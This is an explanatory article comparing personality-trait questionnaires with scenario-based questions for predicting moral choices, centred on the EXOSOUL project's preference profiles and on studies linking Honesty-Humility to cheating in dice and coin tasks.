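# Predicting moral choices: trait questionnaires compared with questions about specific situations

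## What are the two ways of asking, and what counts as predicting?

There are two ways to ask people questions in order to predict their moral choices. A trait questionnaire consists of general statements about a person's character or principles, and the answers give the person a score on a few lasting traits, such as honesty or concern to avoid harm. In situation-level elicitation, the researcher describes concrete situations, asks what the person would do in each, and keeps the answers separate instead of combining them into a score. Psychologists built the trait questionnaires, largely to study why people disagree about right and wrong. Engineers have since become interested in both methods because some of them now design software that acts for people and must predict what its users would want.

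*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a robot that guides visitors around a shopping mall. The robot is leading Alice, who has a small child with her, to the bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, stops it and asks for the pharmacy. No law determines whom the robot should serve. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this kind of moral choice soft ethics, which concerns what people ought to do beyond what the law already requires.

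A psychologist with a trait questionnaire might have asked Alice, weeks earlier, how strongly she agrees that nobody should do anything that could harm an innocent person. Strong agreement suggests that she cares about other people's welfare, but somebody would then have to work out what that implies about her choice between the bathroom and the pharmacy. An engineer using situation-level elicitation would have asked her about the situation itself, for example whether she would let the robot go if she were on her way to the bathroom with her child and an elderly stranger needed the pharmacy. Her answer would cover this case, but not what she would do if she were alone or if the stranger used a wheelchair.

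Either kind of answer can end up in a preference profile, a stored description of a person's preferences that software consults when it acts or advises for them. Reichert and colleagues propose a profile that ranks each consideration from 1 to 5 in a given context. Their fictional Alice gives people with a small child a 4, people in urgency a 3 and elderly people a 2. Bob's ranks for the same considerations are 5, 3 and 4. Alice's request involves a child and urgency, and Bob's involves old age. Adding the relevant ranks gives Alice's request 7 and Bob's 2 under her profile, and 8 and 4 under his. Both profiles favour Alice, so the robot walks on. The ranks can come from the user at registration, from defaults that the software adapts over time, or from feedback. In simulation the robot consistently did what the profiles implied. This tests the arithmetic but not prediction, because a simulation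 with made-up users cannot show whether a real Alice would stand by her rank of 2 for elderly people.

General questions can also supply the information for a profile. The system in *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (2022) groups people by their answers to generic privacy questions and then recommends privacy settings to them.

### Trait questionnaires

A trait is a lasting tendency that people have to different degrees. Psychologists can't observe a trait directly, so they ask a person how much they agree with a set of statements, often on a scale from 1 to 5, and infer the trait from the average of the answers. They assume that one tendency influences all of the answers and also what the person does elsewhere.

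The Ethics Position Questionnaire (EPQ), which the psychologist Donelson Forsyth published in 1980, has two such scales. Idealism is concern to avoid harm, and the statement about harming an innocent person belongs to it. Relativism is doubt about universal moral rules; a typical statement is that "what is ethical varies from one situation and society to another." O’Boyle and Forsyth (2021), in *Individual differences in ethics positions*, cut the original twenty statements to ten, five per scale, and named the result the EPQ-5. Scores on the two scales hardly correlate, so a person can be high or low on either, which gives four types:

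| | Low relativism | High relativism |
|---|---|---|
| **High idealism** | Absolutist: keeps to moral rules and tries to harm nobody | Situationist: tries to harm nobody, but distrusts fixed rules |
| **Low idealism** | Exceptionist: keeps to moral rules, with exceptions where the benefits outweigh the harm | Subjectivist: puts little weight on universal rules or on avoiding harm |

These types come from cutting each scale at the median of whoever took the test. Among the 10,252 website volunteers in O’Boyle and Forsyth's second study, the median for idealism was 3.6. Teichmann, Melchior and Kosteletos (2025), in *German validation of three ethics questionnaires*, gave the same ten statements to 263 German speakers and got a median of 4.0. Someone who scores 3.8 is therefore a high idealist among the website volunteers but a low one among the Germans. Sixty-nine of the Germans got no type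 because they scored exactly at a median. O’Boyle and Forsyth know that statisticians dislike such cuts, but they point out that a cluster analysis, which groups similar respondents without a preset cut, agreed with their types in 89% of cases. This is weaker support than it sounds, because two nearly uncorrelated scores spread people over a square, and a clustering algorithm will tend to divide a square into rough quarters whether or not four kinds of people exist.

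Honesty-Humility is one of six traits in the HEXACO model of personality, along with others such as extraversion and conscientiousness. Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, describe high scorers as people who avoid manipulating others for gain, feel little temptation to break rules and care little about luxury or status. The trait has four facets: sincerity, fairness, greed avoidance and modesty. One statement from the fairness facet is "I would never accept a bribe, even if it were very large." This statement concerns the respondent's own conduct, while the EPQ covers opinions about ethics, and a person can hold strict opinions about harm and still take bribes.

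The Dark Triad scales cover much the same ground but measure unpleasant traits. *The Light vs. Dark Triad of Personality* (Kaufman, Yaden and colleagues, 2019) used a 27-statement version, with nine statements for each of three traits: Machiavellianism, or calculating manipulation ("It's not wise to tell your secrets"); narcissism ("People see me as a natural leader"); and psychopathy below the clinical level ("I like to get revenge on authorities"). People who score high on these traits tend to score low on Honesty-Humility.

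The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) measures which concerns a person treats as moral. In one half of the original, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to their judgments, such as whether someone suffered emotionally. In the other half, they agree or disagree with statements. The developers meant those statements to capture judgments in context, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* fairly objects that they are still general. For example, "It is more important to be a team player than to express oneself" doesn't specify a particular team or occasion. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues have since replaced the original with the MFQ-2, which has 36 statements and gives separate scores for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Agreeing that "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue",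 for instance, raises the care score.

### Situation-level elicitation

The simplest format is a short story with a yes/no question. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) reproduces two of the thirteen scenarios in a questionnaire from EXOSOUL, an Italian project on software that carries its user's ethical preferences. In one, you are about to leave the post office when the queueing machine breaks down, a messy line forms and a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand. Do you stop and help? In the other, ripe fruit hangs in a private park, the gate is open and nobody is around. Do you go in and steal some?

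After each answer, respondents rate from 1 to 5 how much four things influenced them: the consequences for others, the consequences for themselves, their own past experience, and respect for the law. These ratings help distinguish people who give the same answer for different reasons. One person leaves the fruit because taking it is illegal, another because the owner might turn up, and the two may answer the next scenario differently. Donati and colleagues treat a moral preference as a disposition to do a particular thing under a particular trigger, as glass is disposed to break when dropped, whereas a trait score doesn't specify the trigger.

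A pairwise comparison is a forced choice between two outcomes. The best-known example is the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) lists its nine contrasts, including young against old, more people against fewer, pedestrians against passengers and humans against pets. For each contrast, researchers compute how much more likely respondents are to spare one side than the other. The ranks in the mall robot's profile don't force a choice, since Alice could give every group a 5.

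The two methods differ mostly in what researchers do with the answers. The Multidimensional Ethics Scale, one of several instruments reviewed in *The Consequentialist Scale* (Kosteletos, Zioga and colleagues, 2023), presents scenarios in which a protagonist does something and the respondent judges it. Researchers then convert the judgments into leanings towards justice, relativism, egoism, utilitarianism and deontology (the view that duties bind whatever the consequences). This makes the scale closer to a trait questionnaire, even though it uses stories. Teichmann and colleagues criticise scenarios in general because context can sway the answer and each judgment holds only for its own case. For a robot in a mall, however, the effect of context may be what researchers need to know.

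### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

Researchers who report that a method predicts moral choices can mean three things. One is that it predicts a person's answer to a new scenario. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), researchers used a role-playing game to build a moral profile of each participant. A few days later, the participants answered ten yes/no questions on the same ethical theme, and a language model tried to predict each person's answers from the profile.

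Prediction can also mean that people give the same answer when asked again later. To measure this response stability, a researcher repeats a question after some weeks and counts how often people answer as they did before. High stability shows that the answers were not whims, but it doesn't show whether they help predict answers to any other question.

The last is a real act. In *Predictors of Bribe-Taking*, Vranka and Bahník (2018) offered participants bribes during an unrelated laboratory task, where accepting one harmed a third party. People with high Honesty-Humility scores accepted fewer bribes. Kaufman and colleagues let participants keep bonus money or give it to charity.

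A person's answers can predict her other answers without predicting what she does. Alice may say in March and again in May that she would let the robot go to Bob, and say the same about a stranger on crutches, but then keep the robot when she is holding a crying child.

Much of the support for trait questionnaires concerns none of the three. O'Boyle and Forsyth report, as evidence for the EPQ-5, that idealism correlates at .53 with the harm scale of the MFQ. This means that people who agree with some general statements about harm tend to agree with others, which helps confirm what the scale measures but isn't evidence about choices. They state that their studies cannot settle how well the EPQ-5 predicts ethical behaviour.

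### What the numbers mean

A correlation, written *r*, ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Its square, called the variance explained, is the share of the differences between people on one measure that goes along with differences on the other. The variance explained is 28% for the .53 above and 4% for a correlation of .20.

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives consistent results. Internal consistency, usually expressed as Cronbach's alpha, is high when answers to the statements on a scale rise and fall together. In the German study, alpha was .87 for idealism and .78 for relativism. For Honesty-Humility it was .69 in *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions*, which is not surprising for a short scale that covers both bribery and modesty. Some scales of the original MFQ were much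 less consistent. In *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) cite alphas from .69 for fairness down to .24 for loyalty, which is so low that the loyalty statements barely belong on one scale. Retest reliability is consistency over time. When 102 of the Germans filled in the EPQ-5 again after four weeks, retest reliability was .86 for idealism and .81 for relativism.

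Unreliable measures weaken correlations. *Towards an objective test of compassion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, has a handy example. Its author measured compassion with five abstract statements (such as "I am concerned about others") and with 28 concrete ones (such as "I give things to homeless people"), and the two scores correlated at .66. The usual correction divides the raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

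$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{\alpha_x \, \alpha_y}}$$

After a correction of this kind, the correlation rose to .82, which is an estimate of how two perfect tests would correlate. Software that acts for Alice has only her actual, noisy answers, so the uncorrected correlation is the relevant one for predicting what she will do.

Percentages of correct guesses are easier to picture. Suppose 100 people take a trait test and half of them score high. Half of the 100 would give way to Bob, and the correlation between scoring high and giving way is .20. Then 30 of the 50 high scorers give way, and so do 20 of the 50 low scorers. If you guess that every high scorer gives way and every low scorer does not, you are right 30 + 30 = 60 times. With two even splits, the share of correct guesses is always (1 + *r*)/2. Guessing by coin flip would be right about 50 times, so a test that explains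 only 4% of the variance also gets ten more people in every hundred right. This holds only if .20 is the correlation after the split. If it is the correlation between full, bell-shaped scores, and both are then cut at the median, the share falls to about 56%.

The result in that example depends on the even split. Suppose instead that 90 of the 100 would give way. Software that assumes everyone gives way is now right 90% of the time without asking anybody anything, and it is wrong about the ten people for whom a personal profile would have been useful. A questionnaire that also reaches 90% doesn't improve overall accuracy, while one that reaches 95% halves the errors. An accuracy figure therefore needs a baseline beside it, which is the share of guesses that would be correct if the guess were always the majority answer. For a set of yes/no questions, like the ten in *Beyond Value Elicitation*,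 researchers have to work out the baseline for each question separately.

Differences between group averages call for the same caution. In O'Boyle and Forsyth's sample, women averaged 3.73 on idealism and men 3.32. With more than 10,000 respondents, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average, was .92, more than twice the gap. Sex accounts for about 5% of the variance in scores. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man about 62% of the time. Guessing each respondent's sex from whether their score fell above or below the midpoint between the two averages would be right about 59% of the time. Always guessing "man" would be right slightly more often, 60% of the time, because 6,153 of the 10,240 respondents in that comparison were men.

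## What did a project find when it moved from one method to the other?

EXOSOUL, the Italian project behind the questions about the post office and the fruit trees, first built profiles from trait questionnaires. A year later, its researchers decided that these predicted badly and switched to scenarios. The switch is some evidence in favor of asking about specific situations, since the team had tried both methods, but it is weakened because they never tested one against the other.

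The University of L'Aquila funds the project. On the Exosoul website, the researchers imagine a citizen called Aurora, who feels threatened because digital systems make more and more decisions for her. They want to give her a "software exoskeleton", a program between her and those systems that blocks or changes any interaction she would find morally unacceptable. It might be code on her devices or, eventually, a chip in her body. It would handle choices that the law leaves open. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, list some everyday ones: whether to switch off the ad blocker on an independent newspaper's site, lower the thermostat to save energy, or offer an earlier place in a queue to a man in a wheelchair.

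The software needs some information about Aurora before it has any record of her choices. Under the original plan, she would fill in a questionnaire on first use and get a default profile. Whenever an ethical question came up, for example in an online form, the software would use the profile to suggest an answer for her to confirm. Her decisions would then gradually refine the profile.

### Seven traits, two kinds of student

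In 2022, Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues tried to construct the default profiles in *Exosoul*. They recruited 330 people at the University of L'Aquila and removed 13 with extreme scores, which left 317 with an average age of 20.5. An online questionnaire of about 15 minutes measured seven traits. The team measured idealism and relativism with the EPQ-5, adding a reminder beside each statement that it also applied online. Honesty-Humility and conscientiousness had ten statements each, but the team dropped three from each scale because they fitted poorly with the rest. Machiavellianism and narcissism had four statements each. The last trait was normativism, the view that value comes from external norms and ideals. It had three statements, including one that calls law and order a government's most important duty. Cronbach's alpha ranged from .63 for idealism to .81 for narcissism. The idealism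 figure was far below the .87 in the German study.

The outcome came from the same questionnaire, in which students rated how often they did certain things online, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Three questions were about privacy violations, such as using a friend's photo without permission. Three were about copyright infringement, such as using unlicensed software, and four were about caution, such as reading a website's privacy policy before registering.

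Alfieri and colleagues then ran a cluster analysis on the seven traits. A first pass suggested two groups. They followed it with *k*-means, which puts each person in the group with the nearest average profile, recalculates the averages and repeats until nobody changes group. This produced one cluster of 210 students and another of 107. They named the larger cluster "virtuous" because its members scored higher on idealism, Honesty-Humility and conscientiousness and lower on relativism, Machiavellianism and narcissism. They named the smaller one "opportunist". The clusters did not differ in normativism.

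To see which traits separate the clusters, it helps to convert the reported *F* values into variance explained. *F* compares the differences between group averages with the spread of individuals inside the groups, and it comes with two numbers called degrees of freedom, which depend on how many groups and people there are:

$$\text{variance explained} = \frac{df_1 \times F}{df_1 \times F + df_2}$$

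The division into two clusters accounts for 49% of the variance in Honesty-Humility among the 317 students (*F*(1, 315) = 300.85, and 300.85 / (300.85 + 315) = 0.49). It accounts for 45% of the variance in narcissism, but only 12% in idealism and 6% in relativism. So the division mostly separates modest students from those who want admiration, and has much less to do with their opinions about ethics.

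The clusters are also not very distinct. Their silhouette value, which measures how much closer people are to members of their own cluster than to members of the nearest other one, was 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1. Alfieri and colleagues call this acceptable, but it means that many students are fairly close to the border between two clusters.

The team's most impressive figure is 98.7%, the share of students whom a discriminant analysis assigned to the correct cluster. This figure doesn't measure how well the scores predict conduct. The *k*-means procedure had used seven scores to form the clusters, and the discriminant analysis used the same seven scores to identify each student's cluster. Both methods also separate groups with straight boundaries, so a high figure was almost guaranteed, even if no natural groups existed. A cross-validated version, which classified each student by a formula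 fitted to the others, got 98.1%. It has the same problem, because the student's own scores had already determined the label that the formula had to recover.

### Four clusters from theory

Alfieri and colleagues based the second solution on the four types of the EPQ, so they set the number of clusters to four in advance. They named the clusters legalist (86 students), sensible (79), opportunist (77) and virtuous (75). The silhouette value fell to 0.2.

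The clusters differ least in idealism and relativism, the two traits in which they should differ most if the EPQ types underlay them. By the same conversion, with 3 and 313 degrees of freedom, the clusters account for 17% of the variance in idealism and 15% in relativism, compared with 49% in Honesty-Humility and between 37% and 43% in each of the other four traits.

The cluster names also had problems. In the preprint of *Exosoul* (2022), the team matched the legalists to Forsyth's situationists because both score high on idealism and relativism. But situationists distrust fixed rules, which makes them nearly the opposite of legalists. The name "legalist" fits the cluster's high score on normativism better, though this group, which believed in law and order, was also the least conscientious of the four. The published version omits the match but still describes the result as a partial confirmation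 of the theory and as work in progress.

### How much the clusters predicted

Students in the opportunist cluster reported more privacy violations, more copyright infringement and less caution. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are modest:

| Self-reported behaviour | *F*, two clusters | Variance explained | *F*, four clusters | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violations | 26.09 | 7.6% | 8.35 | 7.4% |
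| Copyright infringement | 29.89 | 8.7% | 9.41 | 8.3% |
| Caution | 6.37 | 2.0% | 3.80 | 3.5% |

Using four clusters instead of two added almost nothing. On privacy violations, the opportunists differed from the legalist, sensible and virtuous students, who did not differ from one another. Legalists did not infringe copyright significantly less than sensible students, even though the sensible students had scored more than one standard deviation below average on normativism.

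The privacy-violation scores of virtuous students and opportunists overlap considerably. The averages are −.197 for virtuous students and .387 for opportunists. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen opportunist reports more privacy violations than a randomly chosen virtuous student about two times in three. Alfieri and colleagues print .066 and .093 beside the averages and label them standard deviations, so a reader could easily think that the groups hardly overlap. But they had rescaled all scores to a standard deviation of 1, so these figures must be standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average. Individual scores spread ten to fifteen times as widely.

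If the exoskeleton guessed that every opportunist was above the middle on privacy violations and every other student was below it, it would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The figure is also 61% for copyright, but 55% for caution. Caution is the outcome closest to what Aurora might want to delegate. Copyright is largely a matter of law, and EXOSOUL is supposed to deal with what the law doesn't cover.

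Even these figures may overstate the link between the profiles and behaviour, because the students reported both their traits and their behaviour within the same quarter of an hour. Some people admit unflattering things more readily than others. A student who agrees with "I tend to manipulate others to get my way" may also be franker about using unlicensed software, and that alone would produce a correlation, even if manipulative people pirate no more than anyone else. The answers also describe existing habits. Alfieri and colleagues argue that the profiles should be fairly stable, since personality changes little over the years, but they did not follow up with the students to find out what they did next.

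### The change of mind

In the 2022 paper, the team called its findings "very promising" and planned to add scales for traits such as dogmatism and sadism, and to try machine learning. Another EXOSOUL paper from the same year, *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society*, found generic questions suitable for recommending privacy settings.

A year later, in *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) abandoned the approach. Their main reason was the "poor predictive powers" of the earlier results. They had concluded that labelling people with well-known personality questionnaires was "neither necessary nor sufficient" to determine how those people would act in specific circumstances.

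They give no figure for the failure. They may have meant the 2022 results, in which case they had reinterpreted the same numbers. They may instead have run a further test, but they do not describe one. The team had also changed, and Costanza Alfieri is the only co-author the two papers share. In the doctoral thesis *Ethics and Privacy in the Age of AI*, Alfieri (2025) describes one questionnaire as rooted in moral psychology and the other in moral philosophy. Donati and colleagues trace the model behind the new questionnaire to work that Simone Gozzano, a co-author of the 2023 paper, published in 1997, long before the first questionnaire was found to fall short.

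If the verdict does rest on the 2022 data, it attributes to the questionnaires a problem that the clustering may have caused. Seven scores contain much more information than one label. Cutting a single bell-shaped score into two groups of these sizes loses about 40% of the variance that the full score would explain, so a trait that explains 7.6% after the cut would have explained nearly 13% before it. Alfieri and colleagues could have predicted behaviour directly from the seven scores, but they published only the comparison between clusters.

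The 2022 data also cover only how often students said they used unlicensed software in general, not whether they would install a particular program on a particular day. The study shows that a coarse summary of traits weakly predicts general habits, but it can't show that traits fail to predict choices in particular situations.

No questionnaire could meet the standard implied by the phrase "neither necessary nor sufficient". A trait score does not determine what somebody will do, and neither does an answer to a scenario, since people sometimes act differently from how they said they would. For software that predicts people's choices, it is more useful to compare how often each method gives correct predictions.

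### The objection to labels

Alfieri and colleagues also had a reason for the change that was unrelated to prediction. They wanted the software to respect people's preferences "whatever they are". Classifying a third of users as "opportunist" is already a judgment of them. The researchers considered the earlier approach judgmental even if it only attached a label, because it measured people against an assumed standard of good conduct.

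This is a fair complaint about the 2022 profiles. A twenty-year-old who likes to be admired and thinks that ethics varies between societies has not done anything opportunistic. The researchers chose the labels and could have called the clusters A and B without changing any prediction. But renaming the clusters would not fix the choice of scales. Machiavellianism and narcissism are unpleasant traits by definition, so any profile made from them ranks people from better to worse.

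The team also rejected the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a questionnaire by the anthropologist Oliver Curry, which treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. They argued that people can act rightly or wrongly even when alone or with animals, so morality is wider than social life. They also worried that preferences collected separately for domains such as family or property might not carry over to others. This worry applies at least as much to preferences about narrower subjects, such as post offices and fruit trees.

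### Thirteen scenarios

The new questionnaire, the one with the post office and the fruit trees, has thirteen scenarios, some set online and others offline. For each scenario, respondents make a yes/no choice and then rate four reasons. They have to state their reasons, whereas researchers using the Moral Machine experiment have to infer reasons from people's choices.

The four reasons come from a simple scheme. Alfieri and colleagues cross two distinctions from moral philosophy, between concern for oneself and concern for others and between consequences and rules. Consequences can affect others or oneself. Rules can be public, as the law is, or personal, in the sense of principles that people form from their own experience. Some scenarios put one reason under particular pressure, so that the team could check whether respondents noticed:

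| Reason under pressure | Scenario |
|---|---|
| Consequences for others | The post office queue: do you stop and help the clerk? |
| Consequences for oneself | You use Wikipedia every day and it asks for a small donation: do you give? |
| Personal experience | You find a wallet with €1,000 and no ID: do you take it to the police? |
| Respect for the law | The private park with ripe fruit: do you go in and steal some? |

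The team tried the questionnaire in Italian on 122 people, 88 of whom finished it. Those who finished took 26 minutes on average, which is a long time for someone who has just installed an app and nearly twice as long as the students had needed for the whole trait questionnaire.

Alfieri and colleagues report that the scenarios worked as expected, but their figures support this only in part. In one scenario, the respondent learns of a lie that damages the reputation of someone they know. Fourteen people would not tell the victim. The team concludes that these 14 were worried about consequences for themselves, a reason they rated at 4.36 on average, but they rated personal experience slightly higher, at 4.43. In the fruit scenario, the 76 people who would not steal rated respect for the law at 4.04 on average, which the team takes as a sign that the scenario works. They rated personal experience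 at 4.01, and a gap of 0.03 among 76 people is too small to mean anything. The contrast between the two scenarios is better evidence. The people who kept quiet about the lie rated the law at only 1.71, so respondents do not give every reason a high rating.

Personal experience was the exception, with an average rating between 4.01 and 4.70 in every case the paper reports, whatever the scenario and whichever answer people gave. Those who would tell the victim about the lie rated it 4.20, and those who would not rated it 4.43. A reason that nearly everyone rates highly, whichever answer they give, doesn't help distinguish between them. Alfieri and colleagues first call the result unsurprising, since experience influences everybody, but later concede that it is a shortcoming. They propose splitting the reason into how gratifying the choice is and what it does for the person's social image.

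The yes/no answers have a similar weakness. The paper gives enough numbers to work out the split for five scenarios:

| Scenario | Majority answer | Share of the 88 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your own exam grades through an online loophole | No | 94% |
| Donate to Wikipedia | No | 89% |
| Steal fruit from the private park | No | 86% |
| Tell someone about a lie that harms their good name | Yes | 84% |
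| Urge a roommate to shower less during water rationing | Yes | 80% |

Always guessing the majority answer would be right 87% of the time on these five questions, so a personal profile has little room to do better. The other eight scenarios may divide people more evenly, but these five suggest that the questionnaire often covers things most people agree on, or at least say they do. Two of the five, changing grades and stealing fruit, also barely count as soft ethics. Donati and colleagues later admitted that words such as "steal" bias the answers, and changed the question to use "grab one" instead.

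The pilot of the situation questionnaire tested whether people could use it and whether their ratings made sense, but not whether their answers predicted anything. The team did not use twelve answers to guess the thirteenth, ask anyone the same question twice, or observe what anyone did. So the project had a weak result on a flawed outcome for the trait questionnaire and no evidence of how well its replacement predicted choices. To compare the methods, the researchers would have had to give both questionnaires to the same people and see which better predicted the same later choices.

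### The larger survey

In 2023 Alfieri and colleagues announced that a larger survey, about the size of the one from 2022, was under way. Its results do not appear in the papers that followed. In 2024 Donati and colleagues based a formal model of preferences as dispositions on the questionnaire, but surveyed no new respondents. In the 2026 version of the model, they state that they neither generated nor analysed any data sets. The summary of Alfieri's thesis describes both questionnaires as tools for the exoskeleton and mentions no findings from either.

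They do list the questionnaire's limitations, which concern the step from answers to predictions. The four reasons may be too coarse to describe a situation. The scenarios also lack a formal description of what each action means morally. Software would need one to decide whether a person's answer fits the reasons given and whether it carries over to a situation the person has never seen. Paola Inverardi, who worked on the trait study and on the formal model, has also tried role-playing games, in *Beyond Value Elicitation*.

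## How well do trait questionnaires predict moral conduct?

The EXOSOUL team stopped using trait questionnaires after comparing them only with students' own reports of their online habits. Other psychologists have given participants a chance to lie for money or keep money they could have shared, and compared the results with trait scores. Honesty-Humility predicts both kinds of behaviour. People who score low on it are more than twice as likely to cheat as people who score high. Recent evidence for idealism and relativism, the two scales of the EPQ, is much weaker, because researchers have mostly compared these scales with other opinions or with people's own accounts of their behaviour.

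### The EPQ predicts opinions better than conduct

In the 2021 revision, the EPQ's scales predicted scores on two other questionnaires, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the Schwartz Value Survey (which asks people how important various values are in their lives). O'Boyle and Forsyth write in their abstract that the revision affirmed the EPQ's "predictive and convergent validity". Among 3,765 website volunteers, idealism correlated at .42 with values centred on other people's welfare, and relativism at −.20 with values such as tradition and conformity. The first study had 2,778 participants and the second had more than 10,000, but none of them had to make a choice that required a personal sacrifice.

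Older EPQ studies are hard to combine because two studies of "idealism" may have used different statements. Forsyth and his co-authors reviewed 83 of these studies, covering 140 samples, and found that researchers had shortened the idealism scale in 25 samples and the relativism scale in 30. The EPQ-5 should help because it is short enough that nobody needs to cut it.

Zaikauskaite, Chen and Tsivrikos (2020), in *The effects of idealism and relativism on the moral judgement*, came closer to measuring conduct. They gave the EPQ to 432 Americans online, asked them to judge social and environmental issues, and asked what they did for the environment. Idealism predicted all of these answers. Relativism strongly predicted judgments of social issues, only weakly predicted judgments of environmental ones, and did not predict reported behaviour. This makes some sense, since a person can doubt that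 moral rules are universal and still recycle. But it also shows that a scale can predict moral judgments well without predicting what the same people say they do.

### Why self-reported conduct makes traits look better

Even the result for idealism is hard to interpret, because the participants themselves reported both their principles and their behaviour. As with the EXOSOUL students, differences in frankness alone could produce a correlation. If frankness correlates at .40 with the score on a trait questionnaire and at .40 with the amount of bad behaviour a person admits to, the two scores will correlate at .40 × .40 = .16, even if the trait has no effect on behaviour. Habits of answering have a similar effect, because someone who tends to agree with any statement, or to choose the ends of a scale, will do so in both halves of a survey.

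The wish to look good makes this worse. Zaikauskaite and colleagues cite industry reports in which 30% of consumers call themselves ethical shoppers but only 3% consistently buy accordingly. Such exaggeration can distort the correlation between traits and behaviour because some people exaggerate more than others. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, their rank order and the correlation would stay the same. People who overstate their principles probably overstate their good deeds too.

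Psychologists have tried to catch people who present themselves as better than they are by using lie scales, which typically contain claims that are too good to be true of most people. In *Filling in the missing pieces*, Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024) tested whether these scales predict lying. They measured dishonesty in 1,916 people twice, about five weeks apart, using tasks where lying paid. Neither the lie scales nor the scales for impression management, the deliberate effort to seem good, were related to dishonesty. Implausibly virtuous answers are therefore a poor reason to expect someone to cheat.

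A trait questionnaire can also overlap in content with the outcome it is used to predict. One Honesty-Humility statement is about whether the respondent would steal a million dollars if there were no chance of getting caught. If the outcome is another questionnaire that includes stealing, a correlation may only show that people gave the same answer to the same question twice. The overlap matters less when the outcome is real theft, because a correlation would then show that people who say they would steal do steal more.

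### Honesty-Humility and cheating for money

The best evidence for the trait approach comes from tasks in which participants can cheat without anyone finding out. A participant tosses a coin or rolls a die in private and reports whether a certain result came up. A "yes" earns money, usually €5, and a "no" earns nothing. Researchers can't tell whether a particular participant lied, but they can estimate how many people in a group did by comparing the share of "yes" reports with the share expected by chance.

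Let *p* be the chance of a win and *d* the probability that a person says "yes" whatever comes up. An honest person says "yes" only after a real win, so the expected share of "yes" answers is

$$P(\text{yes}) = d + (1 - d)\,p$$

In one experiment with 152 people, the chance of winning was one in four, but half the participants reported a win. The share prepared to lie, *d*, was therefore (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about a third.

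*Who lies?* (Heck, Thielmann and colleagues, 2018) pooled the raw data from 16 such studies, with 5,002 reports from 4,855 people. The participants' average age was 41, and many came from the general population. The paper estimated *d* for people with different trait scores, using a form of logistic regression that allows for honest wins. Earlier analyses had often ignored these wins and so underestimated the effect of personality.

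Overall, about 26% of people were willing to lie. The estimate was 38.1% for people one standard deviation below the average in Honesty-Humility and 14.8% for people one standard deviation above it. At two standard deviations, the estimates were 53.6% and 8.5%. Heck and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.53, meaning the odds of lying (the chance of lying divided by the chance of not lying) fall by almost half with each standard deviation increase in Honesty-Humility. If the scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a correlation of about −.26 between the trait and willingness to lie.

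Frankness cannot easily explain this result, because the outcome was measured by a task rather than by self-description. Participants might still have remembered claiming to be honest and tried to act accordingly. Heck and colleagues checked this using the half of the studies that left at least two weeks, and sometimes about half a year, between the questionnaire and the task. The link was no weaker in those studies.

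They also checked whether a few statements about stealing and fraud produced the whole effect. Each of the four facets of Honesty-Humility separately predicted cheating, with odds ratios from 0.63 for fairness to 0.67 for greed avoidance. Modesty, which concerns whether people think they deserve special treatment, has no obvious connection with dice, yet its odds ratio was 0.64. This is the paper's most persuasive finding in favor of traits, because it suggests that the questionnaire measures a broader tendency. However, each facet score rests on only two or three statements, so comparisons between facets are rough.

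Most other traits did not improve predictions of cheating beyond Honesty-Humility. Conscientiousness, which EXOSOUL also measured, had at most a slight link with cheating, which disappeared once Honesty-Humility was in the model. Agreeableness, as defined in the Big Five (an older model with five broad traits), did predict cheating, with an odds ratio of 0.75, but it too added nothing to Honesty-Humility. Hilbig and colleagues found the same in newer data, using six different measures of agreeableness. They also found that the "dark" traits, including Machiavellianism and narcissism, predicted dishonesty almost entirely through a core they share. A long list of traits like the one in the first EXOSOUL questionnaire may therefore contain much less information about honesty than its length suggests.

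Heck and colleagues also tested a prediction by the creators of Honesty-Humility that low scorers would be especially likely to cheat if they were impulsive, but would hold back if they liked rules. The data counted against this prediction and a similar one about fearful people. For this kind of cheating, the Honesty-Humility score alone predicts about as well as a combination of trait scores.

The rate of lying varied widely between studies, though. In one study of 650 people, 26.3% reported a win when chance alone would have produced 25%, so hardly anybody lied. In another, 74.2% of 472 people claimed to have won a coin toss, which implies that nearly half were prepared to lie for 25 cents. The studies recruited different people and used different tasks, so it isn't clear what caused the difference. But it was larger than the difference in lying between people one standard deviation above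 and below the average in Honesty-Humility. Without information about the study, a participant's score would therefore have been a poor guide to how likely that person was to lie.

Honesty-Humility is also not quite the same as truthfulness. In the experiments in *Dishonesty as a signal of trustworthiness*, some people who scored high on the trait lied to make the payoffs equal. They reported the result that split the money evenly more often than it could have come up by chance. The pattern did not fully replicate across the three studies, but it fits the scale, which covers fairness and greed as well as sincerity. A profile that turned a high score into the rule "never lie" would mispredict how these people behave.

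### Sharing money

Economic games involve moral choices other than whether to lie. Players decide how much money to keep or give to others, or whether to trust or punish them. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of six such games and calculated how 51 traits correlated with players' choices, some of which involved real money and some hypothetical.

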